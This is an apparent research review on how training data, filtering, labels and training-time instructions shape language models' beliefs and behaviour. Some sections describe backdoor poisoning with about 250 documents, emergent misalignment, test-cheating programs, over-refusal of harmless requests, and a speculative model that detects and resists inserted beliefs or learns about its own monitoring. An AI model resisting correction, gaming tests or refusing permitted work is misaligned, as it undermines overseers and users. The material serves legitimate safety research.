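Adding false information to the training data did not strengthen the filter. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the scientific documents with errors and mixed these into the last part of training. The filtered models then relearned the real facts slightly more slowly under attack, but their test scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, and that the errors were too inconsistent to make the models believe anything in particular. The second explanation would fit *Believe It or Not*, where consistency between documents had a large effect on belief.

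### Removing or rewriting harmful text

Filtering is less successful when developers want to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only on the safest web pages was easier to misuse than one trained on unfiltered pages. The researchers scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken such training. These are the shares of harmful requests that still succeeded:

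| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on the worst pages as well | 25.1% |
| With texts that explain why the content is harmful as well | 20.0% |

The rewritten pages kept the facts but added context. In one example, a bare caption for a photograph of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see harmful content to learn how to respond to it. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is fairly small. The later improvements are substantial, but they came from adding new text, so they don't show that the original harmful pages were useful.

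### Labels for harmful text

Conditional training was an early method for labelling harmful text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a program to score each sentence or line of the training data. They put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. At test time, they prompted the model with the "good" marker so that it would continue with text of that kind. The method slightly reduced the model's general abilities, which the researchers suspected was because the model rarely saw text without a marker. The MeCo models that never had a cooldown were in a similar position.

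Such labels work differently from the tags in the main experiment on implicit meta-learning. In conditional training, the model learns what both good and bad text are like, so that a developer can ask for the good kind. The model doesn't have to learn less from the bad text, so conditional training would be a poor way to keep dangerous knowledge out of it.

Maini and colleagues also labelled harmful passages by inserting a special warning token at random positions, so that it made up 5% of each passage. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search procedure considered several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the warning token. With these labels and the rewritten and added texts from the table, the share of successful attacks fell to about 8%.

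When the researchers used the tags only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, about 30% of attacks succeeded. They conclude that labels need to be there from the start. But the two models probably differed in more than when they got tags, since ordinary pretraining also lacks the rewritten and added texts. Relative to similar models without tags, adding them in pretraining cut the success rate from 20% to 8%, and adding them in fine-tuning cut it from 38.8% to 30%. Early tags still look better, but by less than comparing 8% with 30% suggests.

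Other researchers have since found weaknesses in these models. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and that harmful examples in the prompt could still break their safeguards. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the published model refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When they replaced its fine-tuning data with their own, the rate fell to 17.3% but more attacks succeeded, so some of the model's apparent safety came from refusing too much.

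Minder and colleagues used a more elaborate kind of label. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, including every harmful one, to assess the preceding text against a written list of values. They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and compared them with a model trained on the same documents without comments and with one that did not learn from the harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens.

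Models trained with the comments resisted attacks better than both. They also made better choices in moral dilemmas that the comments had not covered, provided the comments appeared from the start of pretraining. They made risky choices about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without comments. At 1.7 billion parameters, the difference was only about 2 points.

There is some evidence from the smaller models that the harmful documents were useful in themselves. When the researchers kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful text, most of the improvement on a test of the written values disappeared. Commenting on both harmful and harmless documents also worked better than commenting only on harmful ones, perhaps because comments that appear only beside harmful text teach the model less about how to judge text in general.

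However, the resistance to attacks disappeared when the researchers changed the conversation format or suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing. The advantage in moral dilemmas remained after both changes.

### Keeping toxic text

The strongest evidence for keeping bad text without a label comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

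The hypothesis was that a model trained on more toxic text would represent toxicity more distinctly, making it easier to suppress without affecting anything else. Linear probes detected toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data, by about 0.9 percentage points on average.

The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A separate program rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100:

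| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering exaggerates this advantage, because it also did more damage to that model's general ability to predict text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering is a fairer comparison because it left the two models with nearly equal losses, and the model trained on 4chan was still less than half as toxic.

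The benefit of 4chan data for steering peaked when it made up around 10% of the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues say that developers should find the best proportion for their own models by experiment rather than adopt this figure. Their test of deliberate attacks is less convincing. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, but with 200 prompts this difference could easily be due to chance.

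Ordinary developers may not gain as much. The clean text had been through a toxicity filter, so the comparison was between almost no toxic text and a great deal of it, whereas unfiltered web text already contains some. And if a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the more toxic model without the steering.

Labelling is an easier alternative, but it worked unevenly in the same study. When the researchers labelled the training text as toxic or non-toxic and asked the model for non-toxic text, the score in the table's first row fell from 41.4 to 19.0. On a second set of prompts, the score fell only from 31.2 to 30.1, compared with 20.1 for 10% 4chan data and weak steering.

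O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with their own. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and only a small part of its training data contains them, so a filter can remove them. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up such behaviour from many kinds of text. For this kind of behaviour, seeing bad examples may help the model recognise what to avoid. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment has tested both kinds of text in the same models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also notes that harmful pretraining data has sometimes improved a system's safety and sometimes reduced it.

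Moderate evidence supports keeping the text and adding comments or labels to reduce unwanted behaviour. Several research groups have found that removal alone works poorly, but their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the safeguards failed under some kind of attack.

### False claims

False claims are the most likely exception to the finding that large models can cope with bad data. Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on enough documents that call Copenhagen the capital of France to learn that claim. A large model can learn to treat shuffled or meaningless pages separately because they look different from good ones, but a well-written false page may look no different from a true one.

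They argue that such pages are too rare in Common Crawl to do much harm. To check, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. For college biology, they found an average of 2.67 supporting documents and 0.17 contradicting ones per question. But few people spread myths about college biology, so the ratio could be much worse for vaccines or elections. Outsiders can also add false text through public comment sections, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

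Removing a false claim should help most when many documents repeat it in the same form, since Krestnikov's models lost their preference for correct answers when the errors were consistent. Such claims are hard to find. A quality classifier responds largely to style, so it may accept a well-written false claim and reject a clumsy but accurate forum post.

Labelling is risky if the label is just a warning. In *Believe It or Not*, a model absorbed plausible false claims from documents that began by saying they were false. A label that marks a source with a poor record might work better, since tags of this kind changed what Pythia learned. But the evidence for removing or labelling is indirect, because none of these studies compared a model pretrained with false claims removed to one pretrained with them labelled.

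### How filtering could weaken a source cue

Removing unreliable documents also changes what a model can learn about the sources that remain. As an invented illustration, suppose that source A has 90 reliable documents out of 100, and source B has 50. A filter removes 80% of the unreliable documents from each:

| Source | Reliable | Unreliable before | Unreliable after | Share reliable before | Share reliable after |
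|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 2 | 90% | 98% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 83% |

The gap between the sources shrinks from 40 percentage points to just under 15. In general, if a share r of a source's documents is reliable and the filter removes a share f of the unreliable ones, the new share is

r′ = r / [r + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

In the tag experiments, the model's preference weakened as the tags became less informative. A model trained on the filtered data might therefore learn a weaker preference for A. It would also lose less by ignoring the source, because only 8% of all documents would be unreliable, down from 30%.

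By another measure, though, the cue is as strong as before. Filtering raises the odds that a document is reliable fivefold for both sources, from 9 to 45 for A and from 1 to 5 for B, so A's odds are still nine times B's. If a model's preference depends on this ratio, filtering might hardly affect it. The existing tag experiments don't show whether the preference depends on the gap or the ratio, because making the tags less reliable reduced both.

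Filtering could also cause a problem later, if developers fine-tune the model on unfiltered text from B. Having seen only filtered documents from B, the model may treat B as 83% reliable and learn too readily from a source that is wrong half the time. Removing B altogether might not avoid this, because B would then resemble the never-seen tag, and Pythia learned readily from documents with that tag.

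Experiments confirm that the effect of some documents can depend on which others remain. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could make a model link an unwanted trait to a marker in the poisoned examples, even when the poisoned examples had little effect alone. A developer who checks a dataset only before mixing it with others could miss this effect.

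Researchers could use the original tag experiment to test how filtering affects source cues. In Stage 1, one model would train on data in which one tag is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. A second model would train on the same data with 80% of the false definitions removed. If the gap between the tags in Stage 2 were clearly smaller for the second model, filtering would have weakened the preference. If the gap stayed about the same, the ratio of the tags' odds of being right would be the better guide to what a model learns.

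## What does this mean for controlling what a model believes and does?

If models learn more from sources that have proved useful, developers could build up a trusted source and use it to correct a model's mistakes. This is still mostly an idea, because the evidence comes from toy data. The same tendency could make a model too quick to learn falsehoods, social biases and facts about its own monitoring. Researchers have better evidence for two other methods. One trains a model to believe whatever a tag in its prompt states, and the other uses an instruction during training to limit what the model learns from its data.

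### A trusted source for corrections

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that teaching models which sources are reliable could help fight misinformation. It might also reduce social bias, if developers can produce unbiased text and fine-tune on it as a reliable source. A developer could copy the two-stage design by first putting a tag on many documents that agree with the rest of the training data, and later putting the same tag on corrections. The model might then absorb the corrections more fully than it would without the tag.

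The Pythia results give only weak support for this. A developer needs the reliable tag to do better than no tag, and the closest comparison is with a tag the model had never seen. The never-seen tag did better than the reliable one in the two-stage experiment, but not in the single-stage version. Naming famous institutions made no difference in the one test on a large model.

The source would also have to stay accurate. When the researchers put the reliable tag on some false definitions, Pythia learned less from the true definitions with that tag as well. Developers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example that a safety test is a real situation. If they put the trusted tag on such a claim and other training data contradicted it, later corrections with the tag might have less effect.

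The wording of a correction may matter more than its source. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents about six invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They then asked 50 questions about each claim to measure how often the model treated it as true:

| Training documents | Average belief |
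|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| Same, with warnings before and after that the claim is false | 88.6% |
| Same, with the true version of events added | 39.9% |

The warnings had almost no effect in training, although belief in the claims was only 15.3% when the same documents were in the model's prompt. Denials worked much better when they were part of the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". For the two claims tested this way, belief fell to 0% and 7%. A correction should therefore deny the false claim directly and say what really happened, since reprinting the claim under a warning could spread it.

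When journals retract a scientific paper, they often leave the text in place and add a notice at the top. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper. This is only suggestive, because the model may also have trained on copies without the notice.

A model might learn to heed warnings if its training data showed what they mean. This would be close to implicit meta-learning, with the warning as a source cue. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version and got mixed or negative results. One of them thinks a larger attempt during pretraining could still work, because models have rarely seen documents annotated this way.

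### Could a model discount corrections that arrive late?

Developers usually correct a model late in training, and models keep some trace of when they learned things. In the study of training order by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, classifiers used this trace to tell the earliest aliases from the latest with about 90% accuracy. The researchers ask whether a strategic enough model could use this trace to detect beliefs that developers had inserted, and then resist them. If the model found one inserted belief to be false, it might also doubt others it had learned at the same time.

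Nobody has tested this, and it is unclear why ordinary training would teach a model to discount recent information. Newer documents are often more up to date, so a model that tracked training order might favour corrections that appear late in training.

Another result from the same study suggests that many corrections would be hard to pick out. In the main experiments, each alias appeared in only one stage, but in a variant, every alias appeared in two stages, with different questions in each. The classifiers could then identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and this trace vanished after further training on mixed data. A correction about a subject the model has already learned about resembles the variant, so the 90% figure is more relevant to corrections about new subjects.

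Mixing old and new data also weakens the trace for whole subjects. After mixed training, the signal was still 63% accurate. If both kinds of error are equally common, that accuracy multiplies the odds that an alias is recent by only 1.7, compared with 9 for a 90% accurate signal. Training again on data from an earlier stage made the aliases in that data look recent, so a developer worried about the trace could repeat some older documents alongside the corrections.

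### What a model might learn too readily

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the risks of implicit meta-learning for misinformation and bias may outweigh its benefits. They worry about conspiracy theories whose claims support one another, and about social biases that are common or even dominant.

If most documents about engineers assume that they are men, a source that shares this assumption is more useful for predicting the others than one that reports accurately on women in engineering. A model that generalised from how well each source predicted other documents might then learn less from the accurate source on other subjects too. The experiments with partly reliable tags make this plausible, because a tag's track record could outweigh the evidence about a particular definition. Such a preference need not be permanent, since fine-tuning could reverse Llama-2-7B's preference for newspapers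 over novels.

True information could also pose a risk by adding to a model's situational awareness, which is its knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether developers are testing it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think implicit meta-learning could contribute to this awareness if the training data describe similar models and how developers train them. Technical papers about testing AI systems tend to agree with one another, so a model might learn from them especially readily. Developers who looked only at the training loss could underestimate how much a model had learned about their tests.

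However, a model can learn such facts without implicit meta-learning. GPT-3, for example, sometimes answered in German as Pangolin after training on descriptions alone. A preference for technical papers would make the problem worse, but there is reason to leave out details of monitoring and evaluation even without it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also speculate that a model might adopt principles of reasoning just by training on texts that describe them. Their example is functional decision theory, which encourages agents to cooperate with others like themselves. A model that followed it might predict one training example less accurately to make later ones easier to predict, in effect cooperating with future copies of itself. Their experiments don't test this idea.

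### Poisoning and borrowed credibility

Data poisoning means adding documents to a training set to change what a model does. Attackers often use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger training sets protect a model by diluting the poison. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger.

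Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every model size they tested, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. If the percentage had mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether one would survive the safety training that developers normally add after pretraining.

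Because of implicit meta-learning, an attacker might be able to do more with fewer documents by imitating a trusted source, but nobody appears to have tested this. For simple backdoors, the imitation would probably add little, because an attacker already needs so few documents. Clean documents also don't teach the model what should follow a rare trigger, so the attacker has almost nothing to override.

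False beliefs are different, because clean documents may contradict them. In *Believe It or Not*, belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which made up a much larger share of the fine-tuning data than they would of a pretraining dataset. The near-constant count may therefore not apply to beliefs. An attacker would have more reason to increase each document's effect. The null result for famous institutions suggests that just naming one wouldn't help much, but a much stronger cue could, like the mark that increased the useful facts stored by small models roughly tenfold.

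Some cues are also easier to fake than others. Anyone can imitate the style of an encyclopedia. A web address that the developer adds to each document is harder to fake, but false text on a trusted site would still receive the site's real address. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. If models learned more from documents with Wikipedia's address, they would also learn more from the manipulated text. Developers who label sources would therefore need to watch for tampering most closely on the sites they expect models to learn the most from.

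### A tag that supplies a belief

Sutradhar and Roger put the claim itself inside a tag to control belief more directly. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) needs a new training run for each set of false claims. They wanted one model that would believe any claim in its prompt, so that researchers could test how it behaves in many imagined situations.

The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, with several hundred documents for most of them. In their training method, called prompt-conditioned SDF, they put a tag stating the fact before each document and computed the loss only on the document's tokens. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked the model about them. Their belief rate is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source.

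The original Qwen3-8B model had a belief rate of 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised it to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase beyond 100. The variety of facts seems to matter more than the number of documents about each one. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, increasing the documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000.

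The model held the false facts less firmly than models trained with ordinary SDF on one fact alone, giving them up more often when a user twice said that reliable sources contradicted its answer. A larger model with 27 billion parameters also acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but this fell to at most 20% when the researchers excluded answers that cited the prompt. The larger model seemed mostly to follow the tag and say in its answers that it was doing so.

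The researchers tried to reduce this by rewarding the 8-billion-parameter model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag. They found no sign in its internal activations that it represented the facts as false, even before this extra training.

This is control through the prompt rather than implicit meta-learning. The model learns in training how to treat whatever the tag contains, then reads a new fact there when it answers. It never trains on that fact, so the tag has no update to strengthen. The companion experiment that put Pythia's definitions in the prompt worked the same way.

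Sutradhar and Roger tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. All three worked equally well when the tag stated the false fact, but at the two higher rates the model also came to believe false facts with no tag in the prompt. They chose the lowest rate because it avoided this. In a study of implicit meta-learning, however, belief without the tag would be the effect to look for. To test for implicit meta-learning, the researchers would have to train the finished model on new documents, with and without the tag, and then ask about them with only the question in the prompt.

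Control through the prompt is easy to reverse, which is useful in safety testing. The method also preserved more of the model's ability to tell real people and places from invented ones than ordinary SDF did. But it can't make a lasting correction, because the belief depends on the tag being in the prompt.

### Instructions that change what training teaches

An instruction that appears only during training can change what a model learns from its data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were written in Spanish and in capital letters. After this training, the model also used Spanish and capitals when it answered unrelated questions. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they tested this model without the instruction,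 it answered in English but still often used capitals.

The method also worked on mixed data. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the instruction only to the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French. This resembles labelling the documents from one source and leaving the others unlabelled.

Tan and colleagues then applied the idea to emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples made this broader misbehavior much rarer. However, the trained model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, so inoculation only limited how far the fault spread.

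Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reached similar results in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, using smaller open models and four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a model on programs that cheated by passing a visible test without solving the problem. When the training prompts included an instruction to write such programs, the model cheated less afterwards. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training example was a program that cheated.

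### Why asking for bad behaviour can help

Tan and colleagues think an instruction works by making the training examples less surprising. At each position, the model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct next token has probability p, then

gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score = p − 1

If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction reduces the size of this gradient from 0.95 to 0.1. Training then pushes the model less toward speaking Spanish in general, because the instruction already makes the Spanish likely.

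This would also explain why asking for an unwanted behaviour can work better than warning against it. Mayne and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with a warning against a behaviour and then showed it, and some models still learned the behaviour. A warning gives the model little reason to expect the bad answer, so the answer may still cause a large update. However, the two studies formatted their conversations differently, and neither compared the methods directly.

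Results from Wichers and colleagues mostly support the explanation. In four of five cases, instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. An instruction could make cheating less surprising without causing any, but the researchers' measure of behaviour before training wouldn't detect this. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery of mistaken users much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

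Surprise can't explain implicit meta-learning so easily. In the tag experiment, training losses were almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so neither was much more surprising to the model than the other. The tags also differ from ordinary inoculation instructions, which already mean something to the model, because they acquired their role from how well their definitions predicted other data.

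### A learned cue that changes later training

One experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to the two-stage tag design. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when its prompt began "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it began "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers written in capitals, with one of these sentences before every example, and used a neutral prompt to test what it had learned.

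The Bob sentence limited the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The Alice sentence, which was meant to limit the learning of capitals, had a weaker effect. The model became more likely to give uncapitalised Spanish answers, but their average log probability levelled off at about −5, which corresponds to a probability below 1%.

This experiment, which used a newer and larger model than Pythia-2.8B, is evidence that what a model learns about a cue in one stage of training can change what it learns in the next. But the first stage taught the model what to write after each cue, not which cue marked useful documents, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn on their own which sources are useful.

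### Hidden behaviour can remain

Inoculation offers some protection against backdoors. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without one. During training, they told the model that it was malicious only when an unusual token appeared in the user's message. Afterwards, the trigger had much less effect under a neutral prompt. The instruction did not name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples, but instructions that didn't mention a trigger at all were much less effective. A developer would therefore need some idea of how the attack worked.

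The larger weakness is that an inoculated model may keep the unwanted behaviour and show it in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. They misbehaved under several other prompts, including harmless ones that did not resemble the instruction. The original model and a model trained on secure code did not, so the prompts alone did not cause the misbehaviour.

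An invented cue can have the same problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained on risky advice under prompts containing a made-up "quarantine" token. After this training, prompts that left out the token but used similar wording, such as telling the model it was in quarantine mode, all increased misbehaviour, although they had made no difference before.

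Developers who use inoculation therefore need to test a model under many prompts, including ones that resemble the training instruction. If they test it only under its usual prompt, they could miss a behaviour that the model has learned but shows only in some contexts.

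## How can a learned preference be detected?

The most direct way to detect a learned preference is to train a model on the same facts attributed to two different sources and see which version it learns better. Methods that need less compute compare gradients, trace answers to training documents, read the model's activations, or put the sources in its prompt. Most of these need little or no new training, but they are less direct measures of how much the model updates.

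### Swapping the sources

A source-swap test starts with invented facts, such as the opening year of a museum that doesn't exist, so that the model can't have learned them elsewhere. Researchers write a short document for each fact and attribute it to a source. They then train two copies of the same model on documents that differ only in which source goes with which fact:

| Facts | First run | Second run |
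|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Source A | Source B |
| 101 to 200 | Source B | Source A |

Both copies then answer questions about all 200 facts, with no source named. Some facts are easier to learn than others, but this can't favour either source because each fact appears once under each. Using both sources in both runs also cancels out any overall difference between the runs.

Researchers can use real sources to test for a preference the model learned in pretraining. They can also invent sources, if they first teach the model how reliable each one is, as in Stage 1 of the tag experiment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't swap tags on the same facts, but they drew new aliases, tags and groups for each of their 20 seeds, which gave similar protection.

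Suppose the models answer correctly for 40% of the facts when they came from source A and 30% when they came from source B. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or about 4.7 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is then about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Comparing the two sources fact by fact can make the test more sensitive. Suppose the models learn 50 of the facts under both sources, 30 only under A and 10 only under B. The totals are still 40% and 30%, but the standard error falls to 3.1 points, so the gap is now more than three standard errors. Detecting small effects takes many more facts. By the first formula, a gap between 33% and 30% would need about 1,900 facts to reach two standard errors.

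More facts can't replace more runs, because all the facts in a run share the same weights and training order. If the gap had a standard deviation of 5 points across pairs of runs, the average over 20 pairs would have a standard error of about 1.1 points.

### What has to stay equal

Changing only the source's name tests whether the model has a preference based on the name. But *The SMeL Test* notes that human researchers also judge a document by its style and by whether it cites reputable sources. A model could ignore the name and still prefer the source's usual way of writing. Testing this is harder, because a fact may be easier to learn from a plain sentence than from a literary one. One solution is to teach the model that one of two arbitrary conventions, such as different ways of writing dates, marks reliable text.

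The documents should also have the same length and mention each fact equally often, because counting documents isn't enough. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the text. The models learned facts better when the text named things explicitly rather than referring to them with phrases like "the team".

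Even counting mentions is difficult in real documents. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "Buffalo", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds passages about the city. As Gottesman and colleagues retrieved more passages, the relevant share fell as low as 27% for text searches but stayed above 97% for their index of labelled names.

Swapping which source states each fact balances plausibility across the sources, but plausibility can still hide a preference. A fact that the model learns from every source, or from none, can't show a preference. Researchers could use a trial run to pick facts that the model learns about half the time.

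Tests should also include a new source with no record, to help distinguish trust in one source from distrust of the other, and a pair of sources with equal records, which should produce no gap. If a gap appears between that pair, something other than reliability is affecting the result.

Some of the questions should require the model to use a fact rather than repeat it, as in the tests of belief depth. If the researchers compare probabilities, they should add up the probabilities of all the plausible wrong answers, as Krestnikov did. They should also ask the questions again with the original source named, to separate poor learning from poor recall.

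### Comparing gradients before training

Gradients can predict whether the model will learn more from one source than another before it trains on any of the new facts. Researchers would put source A's name in front of a document and compute the gradient of the loss on the document's text, excluding the name. They would do the same with source B's name, then take the dot product of each gradient with the gradient on a question about the fact. If the dot product is usually larger with source A, a small training step on A's version should help more with the question.

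This would be a cleaner comparison than the one in the tag experiment, because the question and its gradient are the same for both sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used different people for each tag, and the gradients on their questions seemed to differ in length for no clear reason.

The main practical limit is memory. A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so a gradient for Pythia-2.8B takes up about 11 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could store only a few gradients at once, so they compared each definition with its own questions instead of comparing every pair of documents. A source swap needs only three gradients at a time. For larger collections, researchers usually compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which loses some accuracy.

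Differences in document length can also distort the results. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior (2026)* computes a document's effect by summing the gradients for all its tokens, which can favor long documents. Scaling every gradient to the same magnitude can instead favor short ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that their method often selected fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which they attribute to this scaling.

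Even a perfect measurement of the gradients would describe only a small first step of training. The gradients change as training goes on, so a preference that appears after hundreds of steps might not be visible at the start. A difference in gradients is therefore a good reason to run a source-swap test, but it can't replace one.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Influence functions apply a similar idea to a model that has already been trained. They estimate how much the model's loss on a question would change if one document had been missing from its training data. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers use an approximation:

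influence of document d on question q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives less weight to directions with sharp curvature, because the rest of the training data constrains the model more strongly there.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The document's gradient is (2, 2) and the question's is (1, 1), so their dot product is 4, which is the influence without the Hessian. If the loss has a curvature of 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, the influence with the Hessian is 2/1 + 2/4 = 2.5.

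The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to compute exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well three approximations work. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part.

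The next test used facts that only the model with the full data had learned. In one collection of text, at most 35% of the ten sentences with the highest influence on each fact mentioned both parts of the fact. In Wikipedia, at most 26% did. With one of the better methods, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one part. The methods were more successful with grammar, reaching 86% for one type of sentence.

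Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points on facts with enough support in the data, so the models must have learned many facts from less direct evidence in the remaining sentences.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, found that indirect evidence can matter a great deal for grammar. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models with about 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that displayed it and found the 60,000 most influential sentences among the rest. Removing these and retraining lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences caused the larger loss for every pattern in every model.

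Influence functions can therefore find groups of documents that matter, at least in small models, but they are less reliable for tracing a particular fact to the documents that state it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution (2026)* also reports that redundant documents make the methods less accurate. This is a problem for detecting source preferences because other documents often repeat what useful ones say. Removing a useful document may then change very little, even if the model learned from it readily.

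Another problem is that the formula uses gradients from the finished model, while a learned preference affects how the model changes when it trains on a document. A high influence score for source A doesn't show that the model was more responsive to A during training. And unless the sources published the same text, a difference in their scores may come from the content of their documents.

Researchers can check influence scores by retraining models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection (2026)* describes a standard check that uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on a random half of a small dataset. The check measures how well the scores predict which versions will have a higher loss on each test passage. Chance differences between training runs limit what the check can show.

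*Rewriting History (2025)* changes the training data more directly, by replacing documents relevant to certain questions and retraining from an intermediate point. This reduced average accuracy on those questions. Researchers could use the same method to run a source-swap test on pretraining data, changing the source named in real documents while leaving their content alone. This would take much less compute than training a model from the beginning.

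### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe can test whether a model's activations contain information about a source. Researchers should check the probe on sources and facts it wasn't trained on. Even if it succeeds, the model may not use the information. A failed probe doesn't rule out a preference either, since the tag experiment produced a preference even when a probe couldn't recover the tag.

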